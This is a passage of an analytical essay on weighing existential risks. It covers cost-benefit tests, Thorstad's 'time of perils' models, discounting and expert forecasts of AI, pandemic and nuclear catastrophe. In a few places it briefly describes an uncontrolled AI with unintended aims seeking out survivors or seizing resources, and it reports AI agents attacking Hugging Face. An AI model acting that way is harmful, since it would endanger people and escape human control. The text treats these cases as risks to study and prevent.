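| Severe pandemics | Natural ones becoming more likely; little evidence on engineered ones | Rising |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Rising |
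| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Stable or falling |
| Asteroids and comets | One impact with global effects in about 10 million years | Stable or falling |

Willis and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards by probability, partly because there is very little evidence for several of them. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, and supereruptions are so rare that the geological record is incomplete. They doubted that even a careful survey of experts would produce reliable figures. They also thought the processes behind the six hazards were too different for a single scale, which would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

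Instead, they asked the same questions about every hazard: how it could cause a catastrophe, what the effects would be, how good the evidence is and where people could intervene. The effects they considered included deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of governments and economies, and the loss of basic human capabilities. This approach helps officials find the weak points in a food supply or a chain of command.

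A cost-benefit test is much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget. Shulman and Thornley's calculation requires an estimate of how far a measure lowers the risk, and an official who refuses to make one will still fund some programmes and not others. A break-even calculation would have been a reasonable compromise. If Congress knew that a $400 billion programme had to prevent a catastrophe in 1 of every 1,600 possible futures to break even, it could debate whether that was believable without agreeing on an exact probability.

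Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans for hazards with good evidence and more research on the others. This is sensible for planning, but the quality of the evidence is a poor guide to the size of a risk. For example, scientists understand large asteroids fairly well, partly because astronomers can track them, but the chance of a major impact in the next 30 years is about 3 in a million.

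### What has happened since

Little has visibly come of the Act. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026), a web guide that doesn't cite its evidence, reports that by April 2026 the government still hadn't published its own comprehensive report. It also says the Trump administration has shifted its attention towards terrorism, illegal immigration and drug trafficking. Meanwhile, FEMA has been occupied with its own reform. A council appointed by the president finished reviewing the agency in May 2026. The official announcement, EIN Presswire's *FEMA Review Council Releases Final Report*, describes plans for a leaner organisation that supports states and local governments, but it doesn't mention global catastrophes.

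The ten-year schedule is itself a problem. In 2024 Willis and colleagues found almost no empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI. Two years later, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Yet the law doesn't require another report until December 2033, several years after the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to automate software engineering.

### Food, power and refuges

If nobody knows which catastrophe is most likely, a government can prepare for the effects that many of them share. Wars, eruptions and pandemics can all interrupt supplies of food, water, power and medicine. The 2022 Act takes this approach to emergency planning by requiring a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, including when several kinds of infrastructure have failed for a long time.

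Willis and colleagues give the example of a severe solar storm that damages the electricity grid. Governments could stockpile large transformers, which take a long time to make, and build small local grids that can run independently. They could also store food to keep people alive during repairs. Spare transformers would be just as useful after a cyberattack or a war.

Food may matter even more than power. Shulman and Thornley cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some scientists doubt the effect would be so severe. Shulman also expects fewer deaths, partly because he thinks emergency measures are more likely to prevent mass starvation. If he is right, food planning could determine whether a nuclear war becomes a global catastrophe.

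General resilience has the great advantage of not depending on an accurate forecast. On Ord's estimates, the risk over a decade is about 0.5% for nuclear war and 0.3% for engineered pandemics. Suppose that better food and power supplies would stop a fifth (an invented figure) of these events from killing 5 billion people. The risk of global catastrophe would fall by 0.16 percentage points, which is worth about $1 trillion to the United States by Shulman and Thornley's method. The benefit would be the same if Ord had the two risks the wrong way round.

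Refuges, whose occupants would rebuild after a catastrophe, are harder to justify by a cost-benefit test. Suppose a refuge holds 10,000 Americans and would save all of them in any global catastrophe. If the risk of such a catastrophe is 1.85% a decade, the refuge would save an expected 185 lives over a decade, worth about $1.3 billion before discounting. That is only $130,000 per occupant for a shelter that has to support them for years. The main benefit would go to the generations who would exist only because someone survived.

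Shulman and Thornley would therefore count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The US Justice Department set a precedent when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would give $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Public opinion on the subject seems easy to change. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but this rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences.

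General resilience does much less against a loss of control over AI. Food stores and refuges help people survive until smoke clears or an epidemic ends. A powerful AI with unintended aims might not go away, and it could look for survivors or take the land and energy they need to rebuild. Willis and colleagues list food and medical stockpiles as a response to nuclear war, but for AI they mark response and recovery as not applicable, because the possible disasters are too uncertain to plan for. By Ord's estimates, a government that relied on resilience alone would leave more than half of the total risk almost unchanged.

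Resilience still has some value against AI at an earlier stage. It would limit the damage if criminals used AI to shut down a power grid, or if an AI helped to start a pandemic. It could also make dangerous systems easier to switch off. A government will hesitate to shut down AI that hospitals, banks and power companies can't operate without, even when it has good reason to. If these organizations have manual controls and trained staff to fall back on, officials can act sooner, while people can still stop the system.

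## The case against giving existential risk special priority

If Bostrom is right that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, almost no other use of money would do as much good. Some sceptics think he overestimates the value of the future, others doubt that anyone knows the probabilities well enough to act on them, and others think people in poverty today have a stronger claim to the money.

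In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts more of Bostrom's view than most critics do, granting that future people count as much as present people and that the best action is the one with the highest expected value. But he finds that if existential risk is high and stays high, reducing it is worth far less than Bostrom thinks.

### When the risk never falls

Suppose that each century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, which has a probability of 1 − r for this century, (1 − r)² for the next, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

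v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 1%, it is worth 99.

Now suppose that a government removes a fraction f of this century's risk but can't affect later risk. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is

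f × r × v/r = f × v

On this calculation, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, the cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 1%, it adds 0.1 points to the chance of a future worth 100v. Both are worth 0.1v. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably not last long afterwards.

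A tenth of a century is still an enormous benefit. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, it amounts to 100 billion years of life. But the benefit can never exceed v, the value of one century, even if the government eliminates all of this century's risk. The benefit also shrinks in proportion to the reduction in risk, so a project that removed a trillionth of the risk would be worth one year of one person's life.

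The case for reducing risk looks even weaker at high levels of risk if reductions are measured in percentage points. A one-point cut is worth a whole century when the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. In practice, a point may be cheaper to remove when the risk is higher, which would offset some of the difference.

Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. Under one, the value of each century grows in proportion to time, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a 20% risk and 5v at a 2% risk. Under another, the government could remove a tenth of the risk in every century forever, and the gain at a 20% risk would be about 0.56v.

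Under the simple model, removing a tenth of this century's existential risk is worth only slightly more than making life a tenth better for everyone this century. This makes ordinary economic growth a much stronger competitor to AI and pandemic measures. The model doesn't change how those two rank against each other, because both protect the same future.

### When the danger ends soon

The result changes completely if humanity is in a "time of perils", a limited period of high risk followed by permanently lower risk. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming that risk is 20% per century during the period.

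| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger ends with this century, high risk is again a reason to act. Suppose risk then falls to 0.1% per century, and let v be the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20v if that risk is 20%, and 1v if it is 1%. If the 20% risk instead lasts for fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive to reach safety, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth hardly more than if the risk never fell.

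The fall in risk also has to be steep. If the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth only about 1.5v, even over a billion years.

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives depends on a large fall in existential risk, because it assumes that a small increase in the chance of survival now raises the chance of a billion-year future by the same amount. If the risk stayed constant, it would have to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that many people who share Bostrom's priorities put the current risk at 15% to 20% per century.

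### Will the danger end?

Thorstad finds three arguments for a time of perils inconclusive. One is the existential risk Kuznets curve, which he doubts for the reasons given earlier. Another is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as a single community. He replies that some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to them. But that may still matter a great deal, since a similar change in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation raises the chance of survival from 1% to 65%.

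The third argument is that settlements on other planets would protect humanity from a disaster on Earth. They would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

The paper leaves out a fourth argument, that advanced AI could end the danger by managing the other risks, because, according to a footnote, the subject is too large for one paper. In comments on the EA Forum *Summary*, one reader called this omission unsatisfactory because AGI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another reader, Wei Dai, expected risk to fall once civilisation had discovered nearly all possible technologies, since it could then defend itself without fear of new ones. A third thought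 it wishful to expect AI to remove almost all risk forever. If AI only halved a 20% risk permanently, the value of the future would rise from 4v to 9v.

AI itself may also be a danger that humanity faces only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, objects that assuming a constant risk per century treats the risk of a single transition as if it recurred forever. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, but says this is a personal judgement.

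The ranking depends partly on whether a safe transition to advanced AI would end the time of perils. If it would, AI safety is worth far more than the simple model implies, and pandemic defences are also worth more because they help humanity reach that point. If AI would leave other risks unchanged, making it safe removes one danger among several.

### Is a small chance enough?

Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, argues that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely for reducing existential risk to have high expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger ends after two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century. If that happens, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000v, where v is the value of one century. The 1% chance therefore adds about 160v to the expected value, and the other 99% of the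 probability hardly affects the total.

Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that nobody should assume the 1% probability without an argument. The hypothesis combines several bold claims: that risk is very high now, will fall within a few centuries, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will stay low for perhaps a million years. He thinks the probability that all of them are true might be far below 1%. Anyone can also invent unlikely futures with huge stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everyone for a very long time.

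In the example above, if the probability of a safe future were one in 100,000 instead of 1%, that chance would add only 0.16v, about as much as the simple model gives without it. Chappell answered that his numbers were illustrative, and that a lasting fall in risk is much more credible than a future ruled by Carol. He is right that showing a hypothesis to be "inconclusive" doesn't make its expected value small. But anyone who relies on a 1% chance still has to justify it, and the arguments about AI are the most promising source of a justification.

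In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog adds that advanced technology might create immense wellbeing quickly, even if extinction eventually follows. In the simple model, some later centuries would then be worth far more than v.

### What other risks do to the value of pandemic work

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated what biosecurity costs per life-year without allowing for the chance that something else would end humanity first. Thorstad recalculates their figures with a total existential risk of 20% per century. He also considers a programme that lowers biological risk only in this century, which is more realistic than a permanent reduction.

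| Method of estimating biological risk | Original cost per life-year | With a total risk of 20% per century | Same, with protection for this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Terrorism and war | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

He compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. Pandemic work that protects only this century has a higher cost per life-year by every method of estimating it.

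These figures rely on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's guess that $250 billion would remove 1% of the biological risk. A programme that removed more for the same money would save life-years at a lower cost. The figures also leave out ordinary pandemics. By the same formula, spending the same amount to remove 1% of a 10% risk from AI would save life-years at about $50 each. The correction therefore favours spending on AI risk over spending on pandemics as an existential risk, if money is equally effective at reducing both.

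### Probabilities that nobody can check

That last condition is hard to test, and so is the 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such figures. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop, so estimates of the risk from AI rest on personal judgement.

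A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does too, except that they never give a figure below 1% and so greatly exaggerate very rare dangers. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

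Critics also object on democratic grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough. This objection matters most for burdensome measures such as bans on open-weight models.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful in policy. Uncertainty also doesn't show that a risk is small. If an estimate of 10% can't be justified, neither can one in a million, so a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess. Officials may need to know only whether the risk exceeds some modest level, as Shulman and Thornley's break-even calculation illustrates.

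Deep uncertainty favours pandemic preparedness, because past pandemics justify much of it. It weakens the claim that growth brings safety, which depends on quantities nobody has measured, but not the claim that growth raises incomes. Among AI measures, it favours research, incident reporting and defences useful against many dangers. Knight Columbia's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) warns that governments have been reluctant to pay for such defences, and that neglecting them now could force more drastic measures later. Pausing AI development needs stronger evidence than stockpiling pandemic supplies, but waiting for that evidence is dangerous if the harm can't be undone.

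### Discounting the future

Thorstad distinguishes two reasons for giving future benefits less weight: people may not be there to enjoy them, and the benefits may matter less simply because they come later. Many philosophers reject the second reason, but the first is enough to reduce the value of the distant future if existential risk is high and constant.

The two reasons lead to very different discount rates. A 20% risk per century is equivalent to a rate of only about 0.22% a year, so a benefit a hundred years away keeps 80% of its value. At the 3% annual rate in American budget rules, it keeps 5%, and a benefit two hundred years away keeps about 0.3%.

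At a discount rate of 3% a year, the case for growth as a route to long-term survival is very weak, because in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation growth improves the odds of survival only after more than two centuries. Policies to speed up growth would have to be justified by higher incomes instead. Pandemic and AI measures that prevent a disaster ten years from now keep about three-quarters of their value.

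The distant future is harder to dismiss if we discount only for the risk of extinction. Nicholas Stern's review of climate change assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which would give humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. If Stern's rate and one ten times lower are equally likely to be right, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%.

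### People who may never exist

Most of Bostrom's 10^16 lives will be lived only if humanity survives. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that it is good to make people happy but not, in itself, to create happy people. On this view, now known as neutrality, nobody is harmed by never being born, so the lives that extinction prevented would not make it worse. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, and it might also be bad because it would end art, science and every culture.

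Neutrality about creating new people removes most of the reason to build refuges for restarting civilisation. Measures that prevent mass death keep their value, whether the cause is a pathogen or an AI. Neutrality can also weaken the case for slowing AI, because Bostrom's calculation about superintelligence includes only the interests of people alive now, who may have much to gain if superintelligence ends ageing. There is still some reason to favour economic growth, since neutrality gives weight to the living standards of people who will be born anyway.

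Even if unborn people count as much as people alive today, there may be far fewer of them than Bostrom assumes. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, about three or four for each person now alive. Projections over many centuries are weak evidence, but they show how much the case for special priority depends on assuming a large, stable population.

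Population models may also change which disasters matter most. Chappell discusses work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who find that in standard models the population recovers better if a disaster leaves buildings and machines intact. A war could therefore do much more lasting harm than a pandemic that killed the same number of people.

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of this dispute by basing their case on the interests of people alive today. On Ord's estimates, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Their programme also narrowly passes a cost-benefit test if they value each year of life at $100,000 instead of using the value of a statistical life, with a benefit of about $412 billion and a cost of under $400 billion.

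### The claims of people in poverty now

Passing that test shows that the programme is a good way for Americans to protect themselves, but not that it is the best way to save lives. If it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive today would therefore do sixteen times as much good by funding bed nets. On Shulman and Thornley's best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the programme would cost $16,000 per life, still about three times as much as bed nets.

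The average combines measures that differ widely in cost per life saved. If the $10 billion for AI provided a tenth of the total reduction, it would save a life for $20,000 on the cautious estimate and $4,000 on the best guess. AI work could then compete with bed nets even without counting future generations, although nobody knows whether that share is realistic. The rest of the programme, mostly pandemic defences, would cost about $86,000 per life on the cautious estimate and $17,000 on the best guess. Those defences would look better if the calculation included smaller pandemics.

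A government and a donor can therefore reach different conclusions from the same figures. American officials who would otherwise spend the money on road safety, at up to $11.8 million per life saved, should support the whole programme. A foundation that could give the money to malaria charities has reason to fund only the most effective parts.

Some people would put the poor first whatever the cost per life saved. Thorstad notes the view that present duties, such as repairing past injustices, come before any duty to improve the far future. A standard reply, which he attributes to Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, is that such duties give way when the stakes are high enough. That reply is strong if reducing existential risk does thousands of times as much good as fighting poverty, but much weaker if reducing the risk does only two or three times as much.

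## What forecasts and surveys say about each risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. That total includes 10% from AI, about 3.3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% from nuclear war and 0.01% from natural pandemics.

These figures are Ord's judgments, not the output of a model. He has explained the 10% for AI as the product of two guesses, a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. He also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure is three times too high and the pandemic figure three times too low, engineered pandemics are the larger risk. In a 2024 talk about what had changed since the book, he said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk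 from nuclear war had risen.

### The 2022 tournament

Ord's figures are one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting events a year or two ahead) forecast similar disasters. Over four stages, the participants made forecasts alone, joined teams, tried to change each other's minds through written arguments and revised their figures.

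The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions about the years after 2030, they also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and rewarded the closest predictions. They gave prizes for persuasive written arguments too.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, against 2.13% for superforecasters.

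| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, experts in that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |

The pathogen figures are the weakest in the table. The organisers feared that debating deadly pathogens would spread dangerous ideas, so they kept these questions out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys, without discussion or written arguments. Williams, who wrote up the biological results, reports that 14 biology experts answered the survey before the tournament but only seven answered the one afterwards, which is the source of the 1.01% figure.

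For smaller outbreaks, most teams of forecasters started from history, which suggests an annual chance of roughly 0.3% that a disease kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. That rate implies a 20–24% chance of such an outbreak by 2100. Most forecasters gave a lower figure because medicine and disease surveillance have improved. They had much less history to go on for biological weapons. Many doubted that governments would want a weapon they couldn't aim, while others expected new technology to enable more people to make one.

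### AI risk compared with biological risk

The ratio of each group's AI risk estimate to its biological risk estimate shows how much the disagreement matters for priorities. The table also includes the 2008 Oxford survey, in which the median participant gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction.

| Source | Outcome | AI | Biological | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% (engineered only) | 3 |
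| Oxford conference | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2.05% | 2.4 |
| Tournament experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 3 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 32 |
| Superforecasters | Death of more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.8% | 1.2 |

AI is the largest extinction risk in every set of figures, and its lead is largest among the superforecasters, who give it the lowest probability. They rate extinction from AI as 32 times as likely as extinction from disease, but that ratio is unreliable because it depends on a biological risk of about 1 in 8,000, and nobody can estimate such a small number precisely. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, superforecasters rate AI and disease as almost equally likely, and nuclear war as about twice as likely as either. The ranking therefore depends more on whether the aim is to prevent extinction or smaller catastrophes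 than on which forecasters are used.

The absolute level of risk matters more for deciding how much to spend. In the corrected version of Jones's model, optimal spending on AI safety is zero at the superforecasters' 0.38% risk and about 8% of GDP a year at 5%. A small programme is easier to justify. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI work breaks even if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by about 0.0015 percentage points. That is a twentieth of the AI extinction risk that superforecasters estimate by 2050, and about a seven-hundredth of the risk that AI experts estimate.

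The two groups' spending choices were closer than their forecasts. The organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share of the $50 billion. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear war overall, but was more underfunded at present.

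### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, 15% of those invited. The team invited everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues. Each participant saw one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
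|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the third answer shouldn't be higher than the first. The wording evidently affected the answers. The questions also cover outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the answers can't be compared directly with the tournament's extinction figures.

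Some AI researchers have complained that the survey leans towards alarm, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. One suspicion is that worried people were more likely to answer. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Together, these points are good evidence against self-selection, but many of the people behind the headline figure had barely considered the subject.

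Self-selection can have a large effect when organisers don't guard against it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered nearly the same question before a talk on the subject, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, while the mean was 18.3%. A quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to the figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

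Opinion on the pace of AI may have moved further. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of the researchers who responded preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys had different respondents, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

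### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them about AI catastrophes under two scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians.

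| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |

AI is about twice as dangerous as pandemics, nuclear war and everything else combined if AI progress is rapid, but less than half as dangerous if it is slow. A funder who accepts these figures therefore needs to estimate how fast AI will progress before dividing a budget.

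The panel hasn't provided the probabilities needed to combine the two columns. In an earlier round, experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario, which is different from giving it a 23% probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out in comments on *Introducing LEAP*. Recent advances in mathematics and programming make the slow scenario look less likely, but the rapid one also requires AI to match people at physical work.

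The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters has much longer timelines than the AI Futures Project. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

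Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts a 62% chance, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. All these forecasts were made before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

AI systems now make forecasts as well. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that AI systems in a new project put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2050 at 8.5%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI forecasters as equal to the best humans on ordinary questions, but nobody knows how well this skill carries over to unusual ones.

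Some much higher estimates count less severe events as catastrophes. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy. A large cyberattack could therefore qualify without killing anyone.

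### Why the two groups didn't converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion between experts and superforecasters hardly changed either group's views. The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' estimates together by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at judging probabilities.

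Participants disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time to matter and how it could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would gain little from hunting down remote communities. Worried participants replied that an AI could use many different weapons and might need to succeed only once. The two groups also disagreed about whether governments would regulate AI well and whether companies would trust it with critical systems.

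Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 6%. The same respondents' earlier medians for extinction by AI were 0.225% and 2%, so the gap shrank from ninefold to sixfold. For extinction by 2200, the two groups gave 3% and 7%, a gap of a little over twofold. The survey questions didn't specify the cause of extinction, but the pattern suggests that many sceptics expect the danger to develop more slowly.

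The tournament's format also made persuasion difficult. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described long, hastily written notes, anonymous teammates, and replies that arrived after they had forgotten the details. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early pandemic forecast. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, which left fewer people to argue the experts' case.

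But poor discussion can't be the whole explanation. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for events in the next few years that would change their minds. According to an EA Forum summary, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. In the original tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 questions about the nearer future, so events that match those shared forecasts would give neither side much reason to change its mind.

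### Selection and wording

The experts were not a random sample of their professions. The organisers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which such risks are a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already believe a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, so the experts' concern is partly a cause of their expertise as well as a result.

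Among both superforecasters and experts, people who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure put AI extinction risk at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts (five people) put it at 0.24%. This favours the lower figures if skill at predicting other people's opinions is a sign of good judgement about the future. But superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting one another, and since they have their own social circle, they may simply know how their colleagues think.

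Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear war, so their answers may partly reflect a general sense of how dangerous the world is rather than evidence about each threat.

Wording can affect the public's estimates even more. The institute asked some college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI in the usual way. It showed others examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were almost a million times lower, roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

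Grace argues that professional researchers are unlikely to make such a large mistake, since someone who means 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair point about the headline figures from surveys of researchers, but it applies less well to superforecasters' 0.012% for pathogens, because even people who are comfortable with probabilities have little practice telling a risk of 1 in 8,000 from one of 1 in 80,000.

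### How good is the track record?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

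Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect all technology to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon removal. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a formula that extended existing trends.

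The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't show which group to trust about extinction.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, but models already prove major theorems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that one model had reached 3.1 hours.

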